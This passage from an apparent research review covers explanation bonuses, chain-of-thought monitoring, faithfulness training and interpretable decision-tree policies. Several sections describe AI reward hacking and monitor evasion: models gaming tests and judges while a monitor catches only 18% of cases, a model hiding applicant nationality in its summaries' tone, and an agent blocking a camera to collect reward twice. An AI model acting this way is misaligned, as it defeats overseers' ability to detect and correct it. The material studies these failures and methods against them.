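| Judge two responses fairly | Strongly favoring the one from Google's Gemini model | 93–100% |
| Write code that passes all the tests | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67% |

In the judging task, people had rated the two responses as equally good, so the true reward was highest for an even split. In the coding task, the misspecified reward imitated a faulty set of tests. The average rate of unwanted behavior was 87%, compared with 5% for the control models trained on the true reward. The controls failed only in coding, where models sometimes fail a test by accident.

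A separate language model then read the instructions and the chain of thought, but not the output, to judge whether the model was pursuing a different goal from the stated one. This monitor flagged only 18% of the cases in which a model trained on the misspecified reward showed the unwanted behavior. In the word-limit task, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write up to three times the limit. In the coding task, the reasoning shrank to a phrase such as "Output code" in some training runs, so the monitor's scores varied considerably between random seeds.

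A stronger monitor helped only where the reasoning contained useful clues, such as a draft of the program or a long list of topics to cover. In the judging task, the models rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response, and the stronger monitor did no better than a weaker one.

The failure occurs even when the reward doesn't contradict the prompt. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the instructions and still rewarded long answers, the monitor's average scores were no higher than before.

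Another test shows that the reasoning could help produce the unwanted behavior even when it didn't reveal the goal. Yan and Hewitt took chains of thought from the models trained on the misspecified reward, gave them to the original models, and had those models write the output. The original models had never learned the behavior, but they now showed it 67% of the time on average. In the word-limit task, the reasoning outlined so much content that the answer ran long. In the judging task, it often ended with the biased score, which the original model copied.

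### Putting the reward into words

Yan and Hewitt noticed that models tend to discuss what is in their prompts. Their repair, *reward description training*, therefore puts a description of the actual reward into the prompt. Developers may not know that a reward is faulty, so the method infers the description from the training run:

1. During ordinary training, the developers regularly save the model's outputs on 50 separate questions, together with the rewards.
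2. They pick the five questions on which the rewards varied most. A language model compares the outputs and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favors.
3. They add each description to the original model's prompt and keep the one that raises its reward the most.
4. They start training again from the original model. For half of the answers to each question, the prompt includes the description. The training update treats every answer as if the description had not been there, so the model learns to bring up the reward without a reminder.

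The other half of the answers, written without the description, provide a comparison. In early experiments, nearly every chain of thought written with the description discussed the reward, whether the answer earned a high or low reward, so training didn't favor mentioning it. When only half the answers have the description, those answers tend to earn more, so training reinforces discussing the reward.

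The monitor then flagged 85% of the unwanted cases instead of 18%. Because a monitor could catch every case by flagging everything, Yan and Hewitt also use two scores that penalize false alarms. The first measures how well the monitor can tell which reward a model was trained on. It multiplies the share of answers flagged in the misaligned model by the share left unflagged in the control model, and it rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The second measures how well the monitor can tell which individual answers contain the unwanted behavior, and it rose from 0.13 to 0.37. This score also penalizes flagging a misaligned model's harmless answers. In coding, some of these "harmless" answers were failed attempts at the unwanted behavior, in which the program failed every test instead of only some.

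Some of the new false alarms were real mistakes by the monitor, especially in the judging task. The description of the true reward in that task accurately said that a tie was best regardless of the quality of the responses, but the monitor found this suspicious when a properly trained model repeated it.

The repair had much less effect on what the models did. The average rate of unwanted behavior fell from 87% to 79%, mostly because one model largely failed to learn to exceed the word limit. Without that case, the average fell by less than 2 points. The method makes a faulty reward easier to discover, but developers still have to correct the reward. The method also requires a full training run before the repair can begin. The rewards in these tests were simple enough to describe in a sentence or two.

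### Tying the answer to the reasoning

Several studies have found that penalizing reasoning that a monitor flags can change the written reasoning without changing the model's behavior. Anwar and colleagues propose an additional reward to prevent this. It uses *mutual information*, which here measures how much the reasoning reveals about the answer once the question is known.

During training, the model writes 16 chains of thought for each question, each followed by an answer. The score for one answer is

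log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log [average P(answer | each of the 16 chains)]

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and an average probability of 0.2 across the 16 chains. The score is log(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39. If the answer is equally likely after every chain, the score is 0, because the choice of reasoning made no difference. The researchers divide the score by the length of the answer, multiply it by a weight, cap it and add it to the task reward. This method doesn't require anyone to label behavior as good or bad.

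Anwar and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot learn anything from the reasoning unless the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer is above zero. This condition is not sufficient, because a chain of thought may reveal a good deal about a program, such as which function it will use, without revealing whether it cheats on its tests. The monitor needs information about the particular property it is looking for, but the reward only encourages information about the answer in general. In principle, a model could also earn the reward by writing out its answer in the chain of thought instead of reasoning, though they did not see this happen.

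The mutual-information reward was tested on tasks with built-in flaws. In one, the model had to write a program that passed two visible tests, so it could earn full reward by hard-coding the results. A third, hidden test showed whether the program worked. In another, the grader for difficult math problems accepted any negative number as correct. Models trained with the mutual-information reward exploited such flaws less often, even when their training also included a monitor's score. Their reasoning covered more of the steps needed to reach the output and remained easy to read. The method could keep reasoning as useful to a monitor as a reward based on the correct labels did, though developers would not normally have those labels.

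This is probably because an answer earns little from this reward if it doesn't follow from the written reasoning. To earn more, a model that exploits a flaw has to write out reasoning that leads to the exploit, and a monitor can read that reasoning.

The reward could also shift the model toward wrong answers. When every chain of thought leads to the same correct answer, the score is close to 0. A wrong answer that follows from only one of the 16 chains can score up to log 16, or about 2.77, before the adjustments. If the cap is lower than the task reward for a correct answer, a wrong answer can't earn a higher total reward than a correct one supported by its own reasoning. But the task reward doesn't protect against wrong answers that the grader accepts.

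### Training for faithfulness

Mutual information is only one way to measure the link between reasoning and answer. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two broader approaches to measuring faithfulness and asked whether training a model to do better on one also improves the other.

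The researchers tested *contextual faithfulness* by altering the model's written reasoning. They cut it short, inserted a mistake, or replaced it with meaningless symbols. If the model uses its reasoning, these changes should make its original answer less likely. They also paraphrased the reasoning, which should make no difference. *Parametric faithfulness* concerns the knowledge stored in the model's weights. To test it, they made the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and checked whether the answer changed.

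Researchers sampled several chains of thought for each multiple-choice question and scored them on one measure of faithfulness. They then trained the model either to imitate the most faithful chain or to prefer it to the least faithful one. They did this with three models and two sets of questions.

Contextual and parametric faithfulness usually improved together. Training on a contextual measure improved parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on parametric faithfulness improved the contextual measures in 47 of 55 (85%). Sun and colleagues recommend the parametric measure as the more reliable target, but these rates are almost the same. The contextual measures differed more in the size of the improvement. Training on the best one achieved about 83% of the gain from training on parametric faithfulness directly, and training on the worst achieved only about 23%. The gains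 were all small, and the best contextual measure's was only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The contextual measures did not always improve together. Training on one of the four text alterations improved the measure for another in only 96 of 144 cases. Models trained to react to an inserted mistake became worse at ignoring a harmless paraphrase in 8 of 12 cases. Rewarding sensitivity to changes in the reasoning may therefore produce a model that also reacts to changes that shouldn't matter.

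In one example, the model is told that rest is good for health and has to choose a good strategy for improving health. Before training, it correctly chose a spa trip, but argued that a spa might not improve health in general. After training, it made the same choice but gave an explanation that fit it better, using the fact it had been given.

Other answers did change. On one set of science questions, accuracy rose in every configuration, by an average of 7.8% with imitation and 6.3% with preference training. On a harder set of logic questions, average accuracy barely changed. Some of the improvement may come from more practice with such questions, but training for faithfulness did not lower performance in the way Huang and colleagues found for language. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the measures are only indirect evidence of what produced an answer.

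### Which of the three results occurred?

The experiments on written reasoning include all three possible results of an explanation bonus: the model explains the same action better, chooses a different action, or gives an explanation that doesn't match its action.

| Experiment | Main result |
|---|---|
| Language reward in *DeepSeek-R1* | Clearer text with similar math results, and a small action shift in coding |
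| Language reward of Huang and colleagues | Action shift toward wrong answers |
| Language detector and judge in *Think Natively* | Text that passes the detector but hides how the model reasons |
| Misspecified rewards of Yan and Hewitt | Explanation that doesn't match the action, without any explanation bonus |
| Reward description training | Better explanation of mostly the same behavior |
| Mutual-information reward of Anwar and colleagues | Clearer reasoning and an action shift toward the intended behavior |
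| Faithfulness training of Sun and colleagues | Better explanations, with some action shifts toward correct answers |

The table may understate the action shifts, because an unchanged average, as on AIME or the logic questions, can hide changes in both directions.

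## What do policies lose when they must be simple enough to read?

The bonuses described so far leave every action open to the agent and change only the reward for each one. Designers who want a policy that people can work through by hand often restrict the policy's form and size instead, for example to decision trees with at most eight leaves. (A leaf is the end of a branch and names an action.) A bonus changes an action only if it exceeds the task reward the agent gives up, but a restriction can force a change however much reward is lost. All states that lead to the same leaf get the same action, so if the best unrestricted policy would choose different actions in those states, some of those actions have to change.

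Suppose an agent has four possible states, numbered 1 to 4, and the best actions are left, right, left and right. A decision tree with a single split can test only whether the state's number is above some value, so it has two leaves, each with one action. If it splits after state 1 and picks right for the other three, it is wrong in state 3. If it splits after state 3 and picks left for the first three, it is wrong in state 2. If it splits after state 2, it is wrong in two states.

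The first two trees make one error each, so they can't be ranked by number of errors. Suppose the wrong action lowers the return by 0.9 in state 2 and by only 0.1 in state 3. If the agent is in each state equally often, the tree that errs in state 3 is better. How often the agent visits each state matters too. If it spends 5% of its time in state 2 and 60% in state 3, errors in state 2 lower the return by an average of 0.045 per step and errors in state 3 lower it by 0.06, so the tree that errs in state 2 is better. A tree with three splits could get all four actions right and lose no return.

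### Copying a network into a tree

Designers often make a readable policy by copying a network that already performs well. In the simplest method, behavior cloning, they record what the network does in the states it visits and fit a tree to those examples. However, one mistake can take the tree into states that the network never visited, where it has no examples to follow. DAgger, a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, addresses this problem:

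1. The network acts, and the designers record each state and the network's action.
2. They fit a tree to these examples.
3. The tree acts, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reaches.
4. The designers add these examples to the collection, fit a new tree, and repeat.

In its basic form, DAgger treats every disagreement with the network as equally bad. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example in which this picks the wrong policy. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best reward is down a turning near the left end, and the right end has a reward almost as large. If the task lasts 30 steps, a policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy on only 1 step, but it earns 0 because it misses the turning. A policy that always goes right earns more than 29 out of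 30, despite disagreeing on 29 steps.

Their own method, VIPER, gives each state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

A state's weight is the value of the state under the network's policy minus the value of the worst action there. States with larger weights appear more often in the examples used to fit the tree. In the four-state example, states 2 and 3 have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the tree errs in state 3. When there are more than two actions, the weight reflects the worst possible mistake, which may not be the one the tree makes.

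Bastani and colleagues tested both methods on the Atari game Pong, with a few numbers describing the ball and paddle as input instead of the screen image. To reach the perfect score of 21, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (branching points and leaves together) and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed only 127 nodes, so giving up one point made the tree about six times smaller. They wanted trees that software could verify, and 769 nodes is small for that purpose, but a person would struggle to read that many.

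### How many actions change, and does it matter?

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) describes copying a network that controls the connections in a power grid into a decision tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. Letting the tree run the grid would therefore change about a fifth of the actions in such states, nearly always to the network's second or third choice. Operators could instead keep the network in control and use the tree only to explain it. This would change no actions, but the explanation would name the wrong action about a fifth of the time.

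The share of changed actions is a poor guide to the loss of reward. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied several networks for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently. A tree copied from one of these networks chose the same action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's return. A logistic regression copy, which uses weighted sums to choose actions, matched the same network in 73.0% of states and earned almost twice its return. The network was a fairly weak player, so some of the changed actions may have been improvements.

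Simplifying a policy can also change its behavior in important ways that the reward doesn't measure. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a decision tree that reliably keeps a pendulum upright. Each leaf of the tree holds one fixed output, so the control signal jumps back and forth between a few values, whereas a neural network's signal is smooth. On a real machine, the constant jerking could cause severe wear, which a score based only on whether the pendulum stays up would not reflect.

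### Forty thousand copies

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues made about 40,000 copies of trained networks. Roughly 35,000 were for classic control tasks, which are small physics problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. Another 5,000 controlled simulated robots in a physics simulator called MuJoCo, and 400 played Atari games from a description of the objects on the screen. The copies came from four families:

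- linear policies, which compute weighted sums of the inputs
- decision trees, in which each test compares one input with a threshold
- oblique trees, in which each test compares a combination of inputs with a threshold
- neural networks with two layers of 2 to 16 units, far smaller than the originals

The researchers measure simulatability in two ways. They use computing time as a proxy for how easily a person can work out a single action, and size in bytes as a proxy for how easily a person can read the whole policy.

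Before measuring how fast each policy ran and how much space it took up, the researchers rewrote it as plain Python code, with every multiplication and comparison written out in order. Without this step, policies of the same family got almost the same score whatever their size, although people in user studies rate large and small models differently. Rewritten trees ran faster than rewritten networks because choosing an action involves only one path through the tree. But a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters, so which policy counts as simpler can depend on the measure.

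On classic control tasks, the copies almost always matched the original networks. On the robot tasks and Atari games, even the best copying method fell short of them on average. Small networks tended to do best on classic control and trees on Atari, but no type of policy offered the best balance of reward and simplicity on every task. A small network had the best balance on LunarLander, for example, while a tree had the best balance on Pong.

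Kohler and colleagues found that LunarLander policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward. In Pong, only reasonably simple policies solved the game. They suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalize by making it less able to fit quirks in its examples. None of their copies solved Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers, compared with 20 for Pong. Across all the tasks, the number of inputs best predicted how simple a good policy could be.

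"Solved" here means reaching a threshold, such as 200 points for LunarLander, 14 for Pong and 3,000 for HalfCheetah, a running robot. The researchers lowered some robot thresholds they considered too strict. In Ringer and Tokic's tests, a network scored 8,898 on HalfCheetah, so a copy could lose nearly two thirds of that score and still count as solving the task.

### Training the tree itself

Some of the loss comes from training a small tree to copy a complex network, rather than from the size limit itself. The tree can't reproduce everything the network does, and the behavior it does reproduce may not be what the task requires.

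Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, separated the two causes by searching for the best small tree. Their method needs a complete description of the task, including the probability of every outcome. It turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can often solve while proving that no better solution exists. They limited the trees to eight leaves and scaled the returns so that random actions score 0 and the best unrestricted policy scores 1.

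The trees scored at least 0.92 on 8 of 13 tasks. On one of the other five, a slippery 12-by-12 grid with holes, the search found a tree that scored 0.68, while VIPER's tree scored 0.19. VIPER copies the best unrestricted policy, which often crosses the right side of this grid, so it used some of its tree's leaves for moves there. But VIPER's tree never reached the right side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left.

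On all five tasks where the trees scored below 0.92, the software ran out of time before proving that no better tree existed. The low scores may therefore be due partly to the search. On tic-tac-toe, VIPER's copy scored 0.80 and the search found only 0.43, so a better tree existed. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) made the search faster by improving the tree in repeated rounds. On a larger task called firewire, the older method scored 0.05 after an hour. *SPOT* started from the tree the older method had found in five minutes and reached 0.64 with the same size limit. A designer who had seen only the older method's score might have blamed it on the requirement that the policy be readable.

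Most tasks don't come with a complete description. For these, *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) introduces DTPO, which learns a decision tree by trial and error. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, DTPO runs the tree for 10,000 steps and estimates which actions turned out better than expected. It raises the target probabilities of those actions, fits a new tree to the targets, and keeps the new tree if it improves the training objective. At the end, each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

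The table compares DTPO with VIPER on six of the 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. VIPER copied the network in the second column, which learned by Q-learning. Like DTPO, the network in the last column learned by a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly. Each figure is the average return over three training runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Q-learning network | VIPER's copy | DTPO's tree | Policy-gradient network |
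|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 306 | 367 | 494 | 493 |
| Swinging the pole up first | 599 | 444 | 414 | 517 |
| Balancing a pendulum | −154 | −207 | −628 | −149 |
| Slippery 12-by-12 grid | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

VIPER did badly on the tiger task because the network it copied also did badly there. DTPO did badly on the slippery grid, where the other policy-gradient method also failed. If a designer could take the better tree for each task, the restriction would reduce the return by almost nothing on three of the six tasks, by about a quarter on the swing-up task, and by about an eighth on tic-tac-toe. The runs varied a good deal on some tasks, so small differences are weak evidence.

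Vos and Verwer also varied the number of leaves and kept the best of six runs at each size. Near-optimal returns required 4 leaves for balancing the pole, 8 for a 4-by-4 version of the slippery grid and 16 for the pendulum. The swing-up task required at least 64, and perhaps 128.

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) found a larger advantage for direct training. Averaged over all tasks, their directly trained trees had 50.5 nodes, while trees trained to copy a network had about 60 in a smaller version and 292 in a larger one. On a pendulum task, the directly trained tree scored −323, the smaller copy −1,251, the larger copy −854 and the network itself −191. On LunarLander, the directly trained tree scored −57 and the better copy −150, both far below the network's 241.

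### Cutting a tree down step by step

Designers can also copy a network into a large tree and then prune it, as Ringer and Tokic did with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree and accepts the change unless the reward has fallen too far, in which case it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. The reward check is necessary because a rarely visited node can still be crucial, for example if it handles a state where a mistake reduces the reward by 0.9.

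Even before pruning, the large trees scored much lower than the networks on the harder robot tasks. The score fell from 8,898 to 5,023 on HalfCheetah and from 3,917 to 1,815 on a walking robot. On a swimming robot, the tree matched the network exactly, and on LunarLander it scored 233 to the network's 149.

The next table shows selected steps in pruning a tree for a version of LunarLander with continuous thrust. The standard deviation shows how much the reward varied.

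| Leaves | Average reward | Standard deviation | Share of network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 769 | 230.6 | 110.2 | 87.6% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 | 63.9% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves outscored the one with 126. Removing branches that fit accidents in the examples may have helped, but some of the difference could be noise. Trees with 31, 32 and 33 leaves are nearly the same, yet their average scores differ by up to 38 points. A designer who picks the highest-scoring policy from such a list will probably see a lower score when running it again. Kohler and colleagues guarded against this by running each chosen policy on 100 new episodes.

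A binary tree with 32 leaves has 63 nodes, not many more than the average tree of Marton and colleagues. If a tree of that size can score around 200 on one version of LunarLander, their score of −57 on the other version is probably due more to the difficulty of training trees than to the limits of small trees.

On most tasks, Ringer and Tokic found a point beyond which pruning sharply reduced the reward. Before that point, pruning often reduced it only slightly. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, their method cut a tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance.

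### Is the loss avoidable?

Vos and Verwer concluded in 2023 that small tasks involve no trade-off between performance and interpretability, and Kohler and colleagues found that a more interpretable policy doesn't always earn less reward. The evidence supports them for many small tasks. In one, an agent must cross a three-dimensional grid in which every cell may destroy it. A decision tree with 7 tests did as well as one with 68 tests that copied the best policy exactly. This counterexample refutes the claim that readable policies must perform worse.

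These results show that a good small policy exists, but a designer may not find it. Vos and Verwer's figures for different tree sizes come from the best of six runs, and Kohler and colleagues picked the best copy in each family. In the 2024 comparison, VIPER's copies averaged 367 on pole balancing with a standard error of 121, so a designer who trained only one could easily get a much worse policy.

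The tasks without a loss also tend to have few inputs. On harder tasks, a tree often has to be large to come close to the network's score. Bastani and colleagues copied a HalfCheetah network that scored 4,189 into a tree that scored 4,014, a loss of 4%, but the tree had 9,757 nodes. Ringer and Tokic's tree for the same robot had at most 1,024 leaves and lost 44%. Their network scored more than twice as high as Bastani's and may have been harder to copy, so tree size alone may not explain the difference.

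Restricting a policy to a small decision tree can change its actions without changing its return. When two actions are equally good, a small tree will tend to take whichever lets it use fewer splits, so the size limit works like a tiny bonus that breaks ties in favor of the simpler rule.

### Does a small tree make a policy understandable?

Almost all of these comparisons use a policy's size as a proxy for how well people would understand it. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) calls this a widely used view, on the grounds that people find smaller trees easier to inspect, understand and trust. The proxy is reasonable when the trees are otherwise alike. Nobody can hold 9,757 nodes in mind, while Vos and Verwer's four-leaf policy for balancing a pole fits in a few sentences. If the pole leans and turns to the same side, the policy moves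 the cart to that side. Otherwise, it moves the cart toward the side the pole is leaning to.

Even a small tree can be hard to understand, though, if its tests use features with no clear meaning. For the game Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and colleagues used a network to compress the screen into 16 numerical features, then fitted a tree to those. One path through the tree tests in turn whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97, and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and ends in action 7. A person can follow this path in seconds without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. Their LunarLander trees are easier to understand because the inputs are quantities such as speed and angle.

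A tree's arrangement also affects how easy it is to read. Vos and Verwer's tree for the swing-up task has 29 nodes, perhaps too many to grasp in full. But two of its main branches mirror each other, one for a cart too far to the left and one for a cart too far to the right, so a reader who understands one nearly understands both. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that people may find a larger tree with clear tests more readable than a smaller one, and that only user studies can settle whether counting leaves is a good measure. Kohler and colleagues did not test their policies on people, though their measures agree with earlier user studies in some respects, such as ranking trees above networks for working out a single action.

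Reading a policy can reveal things that its size and score do not. Marton and colleagues trained a tree to cross a small grid with lava in it, and it solved the task every time. When they read the tree, they saw that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava, with no rule for finding the goal. They then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. Networks trained on the same grid failed in the same way, but their designers could not have seen the problem by looking at the policy.

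## When is a shift toward explainable actions an improvement?

A drop in task reward is a real loss only if the reward measures what the designers want. It does in school mathematics, so the accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues' prover lost was a real loss. In other tasks, an agent can earn a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it, which researchers call *reward hacking*. An action that nobody can justify may be a hack. If it is, an agent that gives it up earns less reward but does more of what the designers wanted.

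### Allowing for a mistaken reward

Let D(a) be the amount by which the reward overstates the value of action a on average. The real value of the action is then R(a) − D(a), and a switch from a to b is an improvement when

D(a) − D(b) > R(a) − R(b)

The agent switches from a to b when β [E(b) − E(a)] > R(a) − R(b). This condition has the same right-hand side as the condition for the switch to be an improvement, so the bonus leads to good choices when β [E(b) − E(a)] is close to D(a) − D(b). An ideal explanation score would therefore be low for exactly the actions whose reward is too high.

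The table applies this to the earlier three-action example, using illustrative chances of a mistake. In one column, an action with a mistaken reward is worth 0, and in the other it is harmful and worth −1.

| Action | Measured reward | Chance of a mistake | Real value if mistakes are worthless | Real value if mistakes do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.80 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
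| C | 0.60 | 2% | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Switching from A to B lowers measured reward by 0.10 but raises real value by 0.04. Switching from B to C lowers real value by 0.17. The agent chooses C when the weight β is above about 1.33, so a weight that high is too large. If mistakes do harm, the gain in real value from A to B rises to 0.19, and even C is better than A.

It isn't enough for the reward to be unreliable in general. If all three actions had a 20% chance of a mistake, their real values would be 0.72, 0.64 and 0.48, and A would still be the best. The argument works only if mistakes are more common among actions that are hard to explain. (A clearer action can also be worth having when the reward is right, as when a legible robot saves its partner work.)

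A designer who rewards explainability can lose good actions that people don't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so the reward contained no mistake to exploit. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy could be a discovery or a way of exploiting the mistake, and people often can't tell which.

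### Replacing later outcomes with an overseer's judgment

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method that accepts this loss. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacks, in which at least two steps are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover such hacks because it passes the value of later states back to earlier actions. MONA cuts this link. At each step, the agent learns to take the action with the highest

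immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. An agent can still learn long plans this way, but it earns approval for a step only if the overseer thinks the step will help.

In two experiments, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) performed two-step tasks. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards at each step. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected what the model learned to do in the first.

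In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then the program itself. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the program earned reward for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer. If every test of a program for recognizing isosceles triangles uses an isosceles triangle, a program that always answers "true" will pass. The MONA model had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

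In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training never named the nationality but conveyed it through the tone of its summary. It praised a Welsh applicant's finances and described an English applicant with identical finances as having very little disposable income. It scored almost perfectly, but its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed the nationalities. According to a post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, the MONA model scored about 70%, the best possible without using nationality.

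The lower score on loans is an improvement only because the designers wanted nationality not to affect decisions, which the outcome reward didn't require. In the programming task, the programs are better by the task's own standard.

The third environment was a small grid where an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original experiment's published data, that a network with ordinary training hacked the task 91.5% of the time and did it as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

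These experiments are weaker evidence for adding an explanation bonus than they may seem, because the models with ordinary training also received the step-level scores and still hacked the tasks. In the programming task, the score for the tests was weighted only a tenth as much as the score for the program. In one run of the loan task, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results barely changed. Cutting the link to later rewards stopped the hacking. If designers simply add an explanation bonus to an outcome reward, hacking may still earn the agent more reward.

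### What MONA costs and where it fails

How much performance an agent loses under MONA depends on how well the overseer can predict the results of its actions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval the agent learns an optimal policy. If the approval equals the expected return under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But an agent trained with MONA would find it very hard to learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, since no overseer would have approved it. In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought monitoring could still catch most hacks.

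The overseer also has to base its approval on a prediction rather than an observed result. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result served as the approval. As before, the model being trained learned to hide nationality in its summaries.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The agent also gains by making a step look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this becomes more likely if the agent can explain its action before the overseer decides. A reader of their post objected that an agent might learn to please its judges with actions that accomplish nothing. The reply was that an overseer who approves a useless click can approve going back at the next step, so the agent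 would be inefficient but not useless.

Heath tested a less reliable overseer in the box-pushing task by replacing the exact approval with simple statistical models that predicted intended and hacked behavior. The best agent trained this way never hacked the task, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack. The result therefore doesn't show whether an imperfect overseer would be safe, or how much it would reduce performance after full training.

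### Expectations as evidence about the reward

People's expectations can also help a robot work out what a faulty reward was supposed to achieve. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) assumes that a person starts with states the robot should reach or avoid, then writes a reward they think will produce this behavior. The reward is misspecified if some optimal policy for it violates one of these expectations when the robot carries it out.

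Suppose a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has confused them and rewards the robot for pressing the wrong switch, so the robot ends up in the unsafe state. Rewarding the other switch would fix this, but the supervisor would reject that reward because they think the other switch leads to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this case to prove that there may be no single reward that works both in the supervisor's understanding of the task and in reality.

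A bonus for explicable actions would make matters worse here, since the supervisor expects the robot to press the wrong switch. Their expectation about the outcome is sound, but their expectation about the action is not. The researchers' method therefore tries to satisfy expectations about states:

1. It finds the states that every optimal policy visits in the person's model of the task, which may be goals, and those that no optimal policy visits, which may be forbidden.
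2. It looks for a policy that really does reach all the possible goals and avoid all the possibly forbidden states.
3. If it finds none, it asks the person about the states that cause the conflict, such as "do I need to avoid this?", and tries again.

On small grid tasks, the method needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the task and the size of the grid. For comparison, a simplified version of inverse reward design, which infers the intended reward from the stated one without asking questions, produced policies that violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new method guarantees that its policies violate none, but only if it has an exact model of the person's beliefs and the person chose the reward by planning perfectly within that model.

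### When better reasoning brings better answers

In mathematics, scoring solutions for sound reasoning can also raise accuracy. An early example, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), compared two ways of training a model to judge solutions. One judge learned only from whether the final answer was right, while the other learned from about 800,000 human labels marking individual steps as correct or not. The second judge scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and lowering one of them to 0.3 reduces the score to 0.25.

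A model based on GPT-4 wrote 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, and each judge picked one solution per question. The step-level judge picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time and the answer-only judge 63.8%. Choosing the most common answer was correct 61.3% of the time. These large judges had been trained on different sets of solutions, but the step-level judge also did better when smaller judges were trained on identical solutions.

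Lightman and colleagues call this a negative alignment tax, because the safer method also performed better. Their experiment shows that sound steps are good evidence of a right answer, which must be true for an explanation score to be useful. But they never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the judge's scores, so it had no chance to learn to write unsound steps that the judge would score highly. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a model is trained to raise that score.

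Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did train the model that writes the solutions. They wanted it to prove theorems, where there is often no final answer to check. A verifier gives each proof a score of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. The prover also assesses its own proof and predicts this score. If both parts follow the required format, the reward is

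0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |predicted score − proof score|) × quality of the assessment

The quality score, from 0 to 1, measures how accurately the assessment describes the proof's flaws. The researchers added the self-assessment because the prover tended to claim its proofs were correct even when the verifier could easily find errors.

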